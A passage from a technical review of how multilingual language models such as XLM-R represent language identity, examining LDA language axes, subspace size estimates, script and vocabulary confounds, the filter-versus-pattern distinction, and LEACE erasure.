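One such experiment would keep the encoder fixed and increase the number of languages in the analysis, for example from 10 to 25, 50 and 100. At each step, a researcher would count the axes that still improve language identification on held-out data. If the count levelled off at, say, 40, it would be an estimate of how many dimensions the encoder uses for language. If it kept pace with n − 1, the number of languages would still be limiting the count, which would then be only a lower bound.

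A control could split the tokens of one language at random into 104 groups and treat each group as a language. The group means will differ slightly by chance, so LDA will still return 103 axes, but these should not separate the groups in held-out data. A stricter version would split each of ten languages into ten random groups. LDA would return 99 axes, and a sound method of counting should find at most nine of them useful. The largest eigenvalue in the first control would also show how large an eigenvalue can get by chance.

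### The other meaning of "subspace"

Studies of multilingual models also report much larger language subspaces when they measure how hidden states vary within each language. Chang and colleagues described each language in XLM-R by the mean of its hidden states and the directions in which they vary most. They computed these from 262,000 token vectors per language with a singular value decomposition, and kept enough directions to account for a fixed share of the language's variance. The median subspace, over 88 languages and all layers, had 335 of the 768 dimensions, and would have been larger if they had chosen a higher share.

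This subspace belongs to a single language, while LDA's 87 axes span the language-specific subspace that all 88 languages share. In the picture of Finnish and Swahili points, each language's own subspace is the two-dimensional floor, and the language-specific subspace is height.

At most two 335-dimensional subspaces fit into 768 dimensions without sharing a direction, so the subspaces of 88 languages must share many. The 335 dimensions are therefore not reserved for one language. This overlap is consistent with the small differences in covariance between languages in XLM-R's middle layers. Most of the 335 dimensions presumably encode information that varies from token to token in any language, such as word meaning, part of speech and position.

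The two sizes can move in opposite directions. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) measured single-language subspaces for English, Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian in three decoder models with seven or eight billion parameters. To account for 95% of the variance, they needed relatively few dimensions in the first and last layers and more in the middle layers, where the language means were closest together.

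Their calculation, as written, doesn't subtract the mean first, so a large mean adds to the share of the first direction and can make the subspace look small. The number of sentences also limits the estimate, because 1,000 sentence vectors span at most 1,000 dimensions.

"Dimension" can also mean a single coordinate of a hidden state. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) looks for language-specific dimensions of this kind in decoder models. One version of the method averages a language's vectors at a middle layer and at the last layer, then selects the K coordinates that differ most between the two averages. The researcher chooses K, so it isn't an estimate of how many dimensions language takes up. Unlike these single coordinates, an LDA axis usually combines all the coordinates.

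### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates come mostly from decoder models, and some use methods without the n − 1 ceiling. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses LDA on sentence vectors from the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 dimensions. With 204 languages the ceiling was 203, but the researchers kept only 100 axes. They had trained a linear classifier on projections of several sizes, and language identification on test data became much worse with more axes.

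The drop is more likely to come from the classifier fitting noise in the later axes than from a loss of language-specific information, which is how the researchers interpret it. Adding axes to a projection can't remove information from it. The result still suggests that the number of useful axes can level off well below the number of languages. But it comes from one small decoder, and the level may depend on how many sentences the researchers had for each language.

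Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steering beyond Language*, used a method that can return more than n − 1 directions. They took 1,500 sentences in 15 languages and subtracted from each vector the average over all translations of the same sentence. They then found the main directions of the remainder and removed them from a decoder's hidden states to improve its sentence vectors. When they varied the number of directions from 1 to 128 in LLaMA-2-7B, scores on a set of English tasks peaked at around 14.

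That is n − 1 again, though here the algebra doesn't impose that limit. Perhaps stable differences between the 15 languages fill the first 14 directions, and removing later ones starts to remove meaning, as Lin and colleagues suggest. But they varied the number of directions with only one set of languages, so the peak might move with more languages. The scores also measure the quality of English sentence vectors, not how much language information remains. Removing the directions even improved the vectors of eight languages that weren't used to find them, including Japanese, Korean and Telugu. Those languages must share some of the directions, so not every new language needs a dimension entirely of its own.

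*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) compares a capped and an uncapped method on four decoders with seven to nine billion parameters, using mathematics problems in 11 languages. The capped method uses the language means, which give at most ten directions. The uncapped method is like Lin and colleagues' but first scales all the differences to the same length. For each pair of translations, the paper measures the share of the squared distance between the two vectors that lies within the subspace.

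| Subspace (Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18, held-out problems) | Share captured |
|---|---|
| 10 directions from language means | 43.1% |
| 10 directions, uncapped method | 47.9% |
| 20 directions, uncapped method | 56.5% |
| 100 directions, uncapped method | 74.0% |
| 100 random directions | 2.8% |

The share keeps growing well past ten directions, so ten don't capture everything that changes in translation. Some of that change comes from differences in wording and tokenization rather than language identity, and these differences vary from problem to problem. On a second set of problems, ten high-variance directions found without language labels captured about as much as the ten from language means, and slightly more in two of the four models.

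Punglia and colleagues then removed the subspaces and trained new probes on what was left. The probes still identified the language with at least 99.7% accuracy in every test, even with 100 directions removed. A linear classifier has little information for telling languages apart once their means coincide, but the means may not have coincided here. The directions came from competition problems, while the probes used school-level ones, whose means can differ along other directions. A subspace estimated from one kind of text therefore needn't cover the differences between languages in another, which makes any single count of dimensions harder to generalise.

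The nearest thing to a test with added languages comes from Bafna and colleagues, who trained small four-layer encoders from scratch on sets of up to 100 languages. They collected the differences between translations and calculated an effective number of dimensions from the singular values sᵢ, which measure how far the differences spread in each direction:

(Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ².

This measure equals k when k directions have equal singular values and the rest have singular values of zero. It is reported for only one setting, with 50 million training tokens per language, where it rose with the number of languages and reached half the dimensions of the space. In practice, training therefore produced an arrangement far less compact than the proof allows.

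Half the space is probably too high an estimate. The formula uses the singular values, although the variance in each direction depends on their squares, so weak directions have more influence. For example, one direction with a singular value of 10 and ten directions with a value of 1 count as 3.6 dimensions, but would count as only 1.2 if the formula used the squares. The translation differences again include wording as well as language. And because Bafna and colleagues trained a new encoder for each set of languages, the increase shows how the representation changes with training on more languages. It doesn't show how many dimensions language takes up in a fixed encoder such as XLM-R.

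## What the projections of XLM-R show, and rival explanations

Liang and colleagues used their LDA axes as inputs to classifiers, while Chang and colleagues used theirs to visualize XLM-R's hidden states. At each layer, Chang and colleagues fitted LDA to their sample of 88 languages and plotted the hidden states on the first two of the 87 axes.

The languages grouped loosely by family in the middle layers and more by script in the early layers and the last one. Chang and colleagues attribute this difference to how close each layer is to the text, because the early layers have just received the tokens and the last layer is used to predict them.

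### Two axes out of 87

"Loosely" is a judgement by eye. Chang and colleagues did not score the grouping, so it can't be compared with a plot in which the family names are shuffled among the languages. They also chose to colour Vietnamese and Khmer the same as Thai and Lao, which belong to a different family, and to give one colour to six languages without relatives in the sample, including Basque and Japanese.

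Chang and colleagues also don't report how well the two axes separate the languages in held-out data, or what share of the total separation the axes account for. That share would be 2.3% if all 87 eigenvalues were equal, but it might be most of the total if the eigenvalues fall steeply. The explained variance ratio that scikit-learn returns would give the actual share.

The first two LDA axes for the 88 languages may miss as much of the differences between classes as the first axes did in the same paper's analysis of parts of speech. With all 17 part-of-speech tags as classes, LDA gives 16 axes. The first three mostly set punctuation, numbers and symbols apart and left all the other tags overlapping.

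The first contrast also depends on which languages are in the sample. Suppose a share p of n languages sits at one point in the whitened space and the rest sit at another, a distance D away. The scatter between the two groups is n·p(1 − p)·D², which is largest for an even split. Indo-European languages make up 52 of the 88, so p(1 − p) is 0.24 for the split between them and the rest, close to the maximum of 0.25. For the split between the two African languages and the other 86, it is 0.022, so D would have to be 3.3 times as large to produce the same scatter. The sample has only six Austronesian languages and no Native American ones. A different selection could give different first axes in the same model.

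### The same picture in layer after layer

Chang and colleagues next projected the hidden states of other layers onto the axes from layer eight. The projections looked nearly the same for layers five to nine, and somewhat similar from layer three to layer eleven. The first ten axes behaved similarly. They infer that hidden states hardly change along the language axes in the middle layers, and that these layers work mainly along other directions.

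Some of this stability comes with the architecture. Each layer of XLM-R computes an update, adds it to the state it received and normalises the sum. Leaving the normalisation aside, the projection after a layer is

wᵀx_new = wᵀx_old + wᵀu,

where u is the update. The projection stays put unless the update has a sizeable component along w. Suppose that every update is half as long as the current state and at right angles to everything before it. After three layers, the new state still has a cosine of 0.72 with the old one, although the layers have done a good deal of work.

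The likeness faded in the first two layers and in the last, so the architecture doesn't guarantee it throughout. The finding also needs a comparison with other directions, which Chang and colleagues provide by repeating the exercise with axes for token position and part of speech. The position axes gave similar pictures from layer two to layer eleven, and the part-of-speech axes from layer one to layer ten, so stability isn't unique to the language axes. The middle layers must change the representations mostly along directions that none of these plots show, perhaps those for meaning, as Chang and colleagues suggest.

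### Axes on which the languages mix

To find the position axes, Chang and colleagues took every sixteenth position in sequences of 512 tokens and drew 8,000 hidden states for each, pooling all languages. On the first three axes from layer eight, the positions form a spiral, and a token's place on the spiral gives its position in the text in any language. In layer four, the positions form an open curve on some axes and, on others, a ring where positions a fixed distance apart coincide. They suggest that the curve encodes a token's position in the whole text, while the ring encodes its distance from neighbouring tokens.

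The part-of-speech labels came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts that covers 61 of the 88 languages. In layer two, nouns, verbs and adjectives fell into separate clusters, and the languages mixed within each cluster.

The result for position is less surprising than the one for part of speech. XLM-R adds the same vector for a given position in every language before the first layer, so position starts out language-neutral. Nothing in the input marks a noun, so the network has to learn what nouns in Finnish and Swahili have in common to represent them alike. But the part-of-speech test is rough, because Chang and colleagues gave each token every tag it has anywhere in the annotated texts. "Run", for example, counts as both a noun and a verb in every sentence. The clusters can therefore reflect what kind of word a token usually is, even if XLM-R doesn't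 analyze the sentence around it.

Pooling the languages also helps to produce the mixing. In the fit for position, hidden states that share a position form one class, and the differences between languages count as spread within that class. Let B be the scatter of the position means, L the scatter due to language and R the rest of the spread. LDA then maximises

wᵀBw / wᵀ(L + R)w,

which marks down any direction along which the languages lie apart. That the languages overlap on the winning axes is partly a result of this preference.

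Still, LDA can find shared axes only if they exist. If XLM-R had encoded position along a different direction in each language, pooling the languages would have blurred the position means together, and no clean spiral would have appeared. So the plots are good evidence that XLM-R encodes position in a common way across languages, and reasonable evidence that it does the same for part of speech. They don't show whether the model also has a language-specific code for either.

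### Five kinds of axis

Chang and colleagues call an axis language-sensitive if a hidden state's projection onto it reveals much about the language, and language-neutral if it reveals little. They then sort axes by the mean and variance of each language's hidden states along them.

| Language means | Variance within languages | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Low in every language | Neutral, and probably of little use |
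| Equal | High and similar | Neutral, like the axes for position and part of speech |
| Equal or unequal | High in some languages, low in others | Sensitive: a feature that varies only in some languages |
| Unequal | High and similar | Sensitive: similar clouds side by side, as on the first LDA axes |
| Unequal | Low in every language | Sensitive: each language is almost a point |

They found little evidence for the fifth kind. Even LDA, which is designed to find such axes, returned axes closer to the fourth. But "low" within-language variance is relative. After whitening, it is 1 in every direction, so the fourth and fifth kinds differ only in how many standard deviations lie between the means. The first two axes are also a poor place to look for the fifth kind, because an axis that sets a single language far apart from 87 others has a p(1 − p) of only 0.011 and would tend to come late in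 the ranking.

The second kind is harder to establish than it appears from the table, because a pair of axes may not be neutral even when the languages have equal means and variances on each axis. For example, two coordinates could have the same means and variances in two languages but a correlation of 0.9 in one and −0.9 in the other. The languages would look identical on either axis alone, but their points would form a cross on the plane, and the two coordinates together would usually be enough to identify the language. LDA would miss this difference, as it would any difference that leaves the means equal.

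Chang and colleagues also point out that two languages can have the same distribution along an axis while the model uses the axis for different things in each, such as tense in one and definiteness in the other. Such an axis would look language-neutral on every plot. They therefore chose features with a known meaning, such as position, instead of just searching for axes where the languages overlap.

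### Right angles in 768 dimensions

Chang and colleagues conclude from these plots that XLM-R encodes its features along orthogonal axes. In one of their examples, from layer four, the vertical axis separates parts of speech, position forms a ring on the two horizontal axes, and each feature can be read without interference from the other.

However, two random directions in 768 dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. The cosine between them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, so 95% of random pairs meet at an angle between 86 and 94 degrees. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they had chosen features unlikely to be correlated.

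Their method also favours orthogonal axes. They orthonormalised the axes, so the right angles in a plot are there by construction, and they do not report the angles from before that step. Pooling also tends to separate the position and language axes, because LDA for position downweights directions in which languages differ, and LDA for language downweights directions in which position varies.

A part-of-speech axis that is perpendicular to one or two language axes could also still lie largely inside the language-specific subspace. On average, a random direction has 87/768 of its squared length, or 11%, inside any given 87-dimensional subspace, which corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees from that subspace. It would be more informative to measure how much of a part-of-speech axis's squared length lies in the span of all 87 language axes and compare that share with 11%.

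Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, take the baseline into account. They studied all 28 pairs of eight languages in three decoders with four to eight billion parameters. For each pair they averaged the differences between the output vectors of translated words, then compared the resulting directions after whitening by the covariance of the whole output vocabulary. The directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular. They note that this can happen by default in a whitened high-dimensional space, so they concentrate on the exceptions. These follow linguistic similarity, which would not happen by chance. For instance, the direction from Italian to Portuguese also partly separates French text from Spanish.

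Their evidence for hierarchy is less secure. The four Germanic languages form a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to the direction for the Germanic family, but any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and the right angle is again what one would expect by default.

The one result here that sets language against meaning, with a correction for chance, goes the other way. In their small encoders, Bafna and colleagues compared the language subspace, spanned by the translation differences, with a concept subspace built from the differences between texts in the same language. From each they kept the strongest directions, enough for 20% of the total energy. They then measured the principal angles, which are the angles between the best-matching directions of the two subspaces, and combined their cosines σᵢ into

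O = (average of σᵢ² − k/D) / (1 − k/D),

where k is the dimension of the larger subspace and D that of the whole space. A value of 0 is the overlap expected by chance, and 1 means that one subspace contains the other. The overlap was generally high, whatever the training conditions and the number of languages.

The overlap that Bafna and colleagues found doesn't refute the plots of XLM-R. They looked at the directions of greatest variance, while LDA discounts variance within a language and so finds different directions. Their translation differences also contain more than language. But the overlap does show that a multilingual encoder doesn't necessarily separate language from content, and that right angles between a few hand-picked features are no evidence that it does.

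### What else the label carries

Samples with different language labels differ in more than language. Greek and Finnish samples, for example, differ in their alphabets, in which tokens occur and how finely the tokenizer splits words, in the topics that websites in each language cover, and in how much noise got through the corpus filters. LDA groups the samples only by label, so any of these differences can increase the distance between the two languages' means.

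As a rough model, the mean of language i is a sum,

μᵢ = g + s(i) + t(i) + ℓᵢ,

where g is common to all languages, s(i) depends on the script, t(i) on the topics and quality of the corpus, and ℓᵢ on the language itself. With one script and one corpus per language, no calculation on the means can divide the sum into its parts. Other data can, by holding some of the terms fixed.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Still different |
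|---|---|---|
| Translations of the same texts | Content | Language, script, tokens |
| One language, same texts in two scripts | Content, language | Script, tokens |
| Translations into two languages with one script | Content, script | Language, many of the tokens |
| Same texts, with shared tokens renumbered | Content, language, segmentation | Which tokens the languages share |

Script and shared vocabulary are largely the same explanation, because XLM-R receives text as token numbers, with no information about the shapes of letters. A Serbian word in Cyrillic and the same word in Latin letters have different numbers. Apart from digits and punctuation, two languages can share many tokens only if they use the same alphabet.

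The separation by script is already there before the first layer. Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023), in *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, examined the starting vectors of tokens in XLM-R-XL, a version of XLM-R with 3.5 billion parameters. A linear classifier recognised a token's writing system, or its type if it was a number or symbol, with an average accuracy of 99.2%. A token's 50 nearest neighbours came from only 1.64 such categories on average. In mT5-XL, a model of similar size from another family, the average was 7.61, and many of the neighbours were translations. If the base version of XLM-R is similar to XLM-R-XL, its starting vectors are enough to explain the script clusters that Chang and colleagues saw in the early layers. The mT5 result also shows that a multilingual vocabulary does not always produce such clusters.

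### Translations

When the texts in each language are translations of one another, differences in topic can't explain why they form separate clusters. *TransliCo* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) plotted representations of 500 Bible verses in ten languages from layer eight of Glot500-m, a version of XLM-R that other researchers trained further on more than 500 languages. The verses formed roughly one cluster per script. But each of the ten languages has its own script, so the clusters could reflect either script or language.

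Liu and colleagues then trained the model further on sentences paired with their own transliterations into Latin letters, to give both versions similar vectors. Afterwards only two large clusters remained, one with the Latin, Cyrillic and Devanagari text and the other with the Chinese, Thai and Korean. The pairs contained no translations, so the training could teach the model directly about scripts but not about which sentences in different languages match. This suggests that differences in script had separated the clusters that merged. But training also changes much else in a model, so the new clusters may differ from the old ones in more than the effect of script.

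Research on machine translation supports grouping languages by family. *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* compares languages in the encoder of a large translation model, using text that exists in all of them, and finds clusters that follow language families. A later summary, *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022), notes that related languages in different scripts can lie closer together than unrelated languages in the same script, and that script matters less in the later encoder layers. This is consistent with the results from the middle layers of XLM-R.

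The two findings differ, though. *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (2019) uses SVCCA, which finds correlated directions in two sets of vectors. Correlations ignore the means of those sets, while LDA separates languages only by their means. SVCCA shows that sentences vary in similar ways in related languages, which could be true wherever each language's vectors lie. Translation training also directly encourages an encoder to match sentences across languages, and XLM-R had no such training.

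### One language in two scripts

The cleanest way to test the script term is to compare the same language in two scripts. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) took 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic, each in its native script and in Latin letters, and averaged the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, a decoder, over each sentence. In the later layers, a linear probe told the two scripts apart almost perfectly, and Fisher's ratio, which LDA maximises, peaked in the same region. Language and content were identical in the two versions, so the separation came from the script and its tokens. If a researcher had labelled the versions as two languages, LDA would have produced a strong "language axis" from this difference in script.

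The probe did little better than chance in the first layers. This is surprising because those layers are closest to the tokens, and Hindi in Devanagari and Hindi in Latin letters share hardly any tokens. The cause may be that hidden states in the early layers of such decoders tend to be small, and a probe that penalizes large weights can fail on small inputs even when the classes are separable. LDA would not have this problem, because it does not depend on scale. The result is therefore weak evidence of where script information first appears, and it gives no reason to question the early script clusters in XLM-R.

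Gurgurov and colleagues also found that a direction averaged over Hindi and Arabic usually switched output in other non-Latin scripts, such as Greek and Thai, into Latin letters. This is relevant to the additive model because it suggests that many languages share a direction for at least one contrast, the one between Latin and non-Latin scripts.

Two other studies of decoders seem to disagree about how deep the effect of script goes. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for language-associated units, meaning neurons or learned features that are active mainly for one language. They identified these units separately for native text and for a romanised copy, then compared the two sets using Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either, which runs from 0 to 1. The similarity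 was typically below 0.3, and it was close to zero between romanised text and English. Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect. Languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai and Japanese, often kept a similarity above 0.7. The units that seem to mark Hindi therefore respond largely to its script, Devanagari.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) uses Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters that correspond almost exactly. Karne recorded which learned features were active at the last token of each of 30 sentences in five Gemma models, with paraphrases and unrelated sentences for comparison.

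| Pair of sentences | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, two scripts | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Unrelated sentences, same language and script | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, two scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

The last three rows are the most relevant to language axes. Between unrelated sentences, a change of script did not lower the average similarity, but a change of language lowered it from 0.28 to 0.19, so language identity in these models involves more than script.

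Both results can be right. Verma and colleagues selected the units most specific to one language, which would easily include a unit that fires only for Devanagari. Karne counted all active features, most of which presumably relate to content. A Serbian sentence may keep most of its features when the script changes and still lose nearly all of those that mark its language. Serbian is also common in both scripts, whereas Verma and colleagues romanised their text by machine, producing a form that may have been rare in the models' training data. Larger models could translate the romanised text fairly well, but familiarity may still affect which units respond.

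LDA is closer to the approach of Verma and colleagues, because it also finds whatever best distinguishes the labels. Their result is therefore the stronger reason to doubt that an LDA axis represents language. However, they found that a language's grammar, sounds and ancestry were easiest to predict from the units that responded to both scripts. Groupings by family may therefore reflect something other than script, even if the sharpest separation between individual languages reflects script.

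These experiments used decoders, but an equivalent one for XLM-R would take little work. A researcher could fit the axes to the 88 languages as before, then project the same Serbian text onto them in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. If the two sets of points overlapped in the middle layers, the axes would reflect more than script. Croatian, which is very close to Serbian and uses Latin letters, would provide a distance for comparison.

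### Shared tokens with all else equal

Transliteration changes which tokens two languages share, but also how many pieces a word breaks into and how often each piece occurs. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) reduces this problem by training models on the same eight-language text in native script, Latin letters and phonetic notation, always with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, though the three versions still divide words differently. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025) goes further and treats shared characters, shared tokens and shared pronunciation as separate factors, again with models trained from scratch.

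In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) varied how many tokens two languages share by renumbering them. They tokenized English and a second language with XLM-R's tokenizer, whose vocabulary has N entries. In one condition, they added N to every token ID in the second language, so the two languages shared no tokens. In the others, they left some or all of the shared tokens unchanged. The sentences, token boundaries and token frequencies within each language stayed the same. They trained 24 small decoders, covering six language pairs and four degrees of sharing.

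At layer six, they compared each token's average vector in English with its average vector in the other language, for 500 tokens with similar meanings in both languages and 500 whose meanings differ. With full sharing, the first group was more similar across languages than the second by 1.3 to 5.1 standard deviations. Without sharing, the gap shrank to between 0.5 and 1.0. When the languages shared only the tokens whose meanings differ, the second group was more similar than the first for Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. Tokens with unrelated meanings ended up close together because they had the same token ID.

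So changing the vocabulary alone can rearrange hidden states. This is the strongest evidence for the rival explanation, because the languages, the texts and all other factors were held fixed. However, the models are small and bilingual, and the comparison concerns individual tokens. Fitting LDA to each of the four models for one language pair would show directly how much of the separation between the languages depends on shared tokens. Some alignment remained without any shared tokens, so the structure of the languages contributes too.

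Chang and colleagues already have what they need for a simpler control on XLM-R itself. They list 945 tokens that occur in at least 90% of the 88 languages, mostly punctuation, numbers and short strings of Latin letters. These tokens account for roughly a quarter of the unmodified model's predictions. LDA could be fitted only to their hidden states, with each token equally frequent in every language, so that it could not separate the languages by which tokens occur. If a comma in a Finnish text were still separated from a comma in a Swahili text, the difference would have to come from the context.

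### Topics and corpora

Chang and colleagues think their axes probably partly reflect differences in topic. Their text comes from OSCAR, a collection of filtered web pages whose language sections vary widely in size and quality. They wanted 512 sequences per language for their larger calculations, and only Sundanese and Javanese fell short. The Sundanese section has about 70,000 tokens, enough for just 137 sequences, so a handful of websites could determine what a typical Sundanese hidden state looks like.

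Sundanese and Javanese make up a third of the Austronesian languages in the sample. If they appear side by side on the plot, the reason might be their common ancestry, but it might also be that their corpora are both small and untidy. The same doubt applies to related languages spoken in the same region, because their websites cover the same news and places.

Collections of translations such as FLORES, which Gurgurov and colleagues and Verma and colleagues used, make it possible to check whether differences in topic contribute to the separation between languages. One option is to fit the axes on web text and then project translations of the same sentences onto them. Any separation that came from topic should shrink, while separation due to language or script should remain. Fitting a second set of axes on the translations and comparing the two sets would show how far topic had rotated the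 original axes. However, translators tend to follow the wording of the source, which may make languages look more alike than they are in ordinary text.

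## The axis that reads language is not the direction in which languages differ

An LDA axis can put a large weight on a coordinate whose values are distributed identically in every language. So if the first LDA axis of a multilingual encoder has its largest weight on, say, coordinate 300, we can't safely conclude that the encoder encodes language in that coordinate, even with translated texts in a single script and unlimited data.

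### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem for brain recordings by distinguishing filters from patterns. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal as a weighted sum of the measurements. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement.

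In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the brain signal appears only in the first channel. The filter's two weights are equal in magnitude, and the fact that both are nonzero implies only that at least one channel contains the signal.

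An LDA axis is a filter. For two languages it is w = S_w⁻¹δ, where the pattern δ = μ₁ − μ₂ is the difference between the language means. Tokens of the same language also vary in word meaning, part of speech, position and other ways. Multiplying by S_w⁻¹ turns δ into the weights that best cancel this variation.

### Two languages and a correlation of 0.9

Suppose that the hidden states have two coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within a language, and that the correlation between them is 0.9. The language means differ by δ = (1, 0), so the second coordinate carries no difference between the languages. The LDA axis is

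w = S_w⁻¹δ = (1, −0.9)/0.19.

The second coordinate is useful because it predicts the first. Within a language, the best linear prediction of the first coordinate is 0.9 times the second, and subtracting this prediction reduces the variance from 1 to 0.19. The difference between the means remains 1, so the separation rises from 1 standard deviation to 1/√0.19, or 2.29. With Gaussian clouds of equal size, the error rate falls from 31% to 13%.

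We can learn little about a coordinate from its weight, as examples with other mean differences but the same variances and correlation show. In these examples, each axis is scaled so that its first weight is 1.

| Difference between means | LDA axis | Separation along the axis | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, −0.90) | 2.29 | No difference, large weight |
| (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.73) | 1.36 | Positive difference, negative weight |
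| (1, 0.9) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | Large difference, no weight |

In the last row, the second coordinate differs between the languages almost as much as the first, but it provides no additional information.

The distinction also matters when removing language from the representations. In the earlier example with δ = (1, 0), projecting out the LDA axis orthogonally leaves only the direction (0.9, 1). The language means still differ by about 0.49 standard deviations along this direction, so a new classifier would be wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Projecting out δ instead leaves only the second coordinate, where the means are equal.

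Conversely, a drop in an existing classifier's accuracy doesn't prove that the deleted part differed between languages. The language means don't differ in the second coordinate, yet deleting it lowers the original LDA classifier's accuracy from 87% to 69%, because the classifier can no longer cancel the shared variation.

In the decoder experiments of Punglia and colleagues, probes trained after the projection could still identify the language, but probes trained before it often failed. Removing the ten directions computed from language means lowered the accuracy of a probe trained on unedited hidden states to between 24% and 36% in three of four models, at the layers the researchers singled out. Removing ten high-variance directions found without language labels also caused large drops in those three models.

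### From the axis back to the means

Multiplying an LDA axis by the within-language covariance converts the filter into its pattern. With two languages, S_w w = S_w S_w⁻¹δ = δ. With more languages, the eigenvalue equation S_b w = λS_w w gives

S_w w = (1/λ) · Σᵢ cᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄), where cᵢ = wᵀ(μᵢ − μ̄).

The pattern is thus a weighted sum of the deviations of the language means from the overall mean. Each language's weight cᵢ is its position on the axis, so languages at the two ends contribute most and those near the middle contribute little.

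Haufe and colleagues prove a more general formula for any set of linear filters. The patterns are the columns of ΣWΣ_s⁻¹, where the columns of W are the filters, Σ is the covariance of all the data, and Σ_s is the covariance of the extracted scores. For LDA axes, this gives the same directions as S_w w, because the scores are uncorrelated and the scatter of the means changes only the length of each pattern. The orthonormalised axes that Chang and colleagues plotted for XLM-R usually have correlated scores, so converting them to patterns requires the full formula.

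The earlier example of languages A, B and C shows that an LDA axis and its pattern can point in very different directions even when the coordinates are uncorrelated within each language. The first LDA axis was (−0.02, 1.00), but its pattern, scaled to length one, is (−0.91, 0.41), which lies mostly along the first coordinate. This axis separates C from A and B, and C differs from their midpoint by (−2, 1). LDA gives almost no weight to the larger part of this difference because the first coordinate has a hundred times the variance of the second within each language.

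A "language-specific subspace" can therefore mean either the space spanned by the n − 1 LDA axes, which is used to read language, or the space spanned by their patterns, in which the language means differ. DensRay also finds the second space when its weights turn both sums into averages. The two spaces have the same number of dimensions, but in the two-language example they are lines 42 degrees apart.

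This also weakens the inference from perpendicular axes in XLM-R. The position and language axes that Chang and colleagues compared are filters, and two filters can be perpendicular when the corresponding patterns are not. Their scatter plots don't have this problem as long as the reader interprets the plotted values as scores, which filters are meant to produce.

### How wide the gap gets

Haufe and colleagues compared filters with the known true pattern in simulated 64-channel recordings. Over 100 data sets, the weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with that pattern. Penalising large weights raised the correlation to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, and converting the filters into patterns raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99. Most of the filters also had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained only the distracting signal. These weights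 recurred across data sets and would have been significant in a statistical test.

So a stable weight doesn't necessarily show where the signal is. Regularisation changes the weights but doesn't fix this problem. With shrinkage α, the LDA axis in the two-language example becomes (1, −0.9(1 − α)), so at α = 0.5 the second weight is −0.45. The difference between the means is still (1, 0).

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared filters and patterns in image classifiers. For example, they added a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions and took the resulting change in activations as the true direction. Differences between class means matched this direction better than classifier weights did at every layer of the network they examined, although the weights separated the two kinds of image better. The comparison somewhat favours patterns, because the average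 change from adding a timestamp is itself a difference between means. But it confirms that researchers who want to know how activations change should not choose a direction by how accurately it separates the classes.

The gap can be even wider in language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 probes on hidden states from two decoders with seven and eight billion parameters. The probes predicted whether a hidden state from the model's written-out reasoning would lead to the right answer when inserted into a run where the model had to answer immediately. The patterns converted from the probe weights were almost identical to the differences between class means, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the patterns was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other,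 or angles of 73 and 77 degrees.

At a cosine of 0.30, projecting out the filter would leave the mean difference with 95% of its length. The weights also varied more than the patterns when the training questions changed. Among five versions of the same probe, the least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.82 or 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the patterns. These classes are unrelated to language, so the figures can't be carried over to XLM-R. Making the same comparison there would require only the language means and S_w, which LDA already computes.

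### Reading along one vector and subtracting along another

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) uses the filter and the pattern together to erase a label such as language. The paper first proves that a set of vectors contains no linearly readable information about its labels if and only if all class means are equal. When they are equal, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant one under any convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises.

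If all languages have the same mean, a linear predictor has the same average output for every language, because its average output for a language equals its output at that language's mean. With a convex loss, the predictor's average loss over each language is at least the loss at that average output, so a constant predictor with that output does at least as well. Conversely, Belrose and colleagues show that if a constant predictor is optimal for logistic regression's loss, the means must be equal.

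Projecting out the differences between the language means makes the means equal. Unlike subtracting each language's own mean, this doesn't require knowing the input's language, but it can remove more than necessary. LEACE equalises the means with the smallest average squared change to the vectors of any affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift).

For two languages, take hidden states x with the overall mean already subtracted, and let Σ be their total covariance. LEACE whitens the states with Σ^(−1/2), which turns δ into Σ^(−1/2)δ. It removes the component along that vector and then undoes the whitening:

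x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) · [Σ^(−1/2)δ δᵀΣ^(−1/2) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] · Σ^(−1/2)x.

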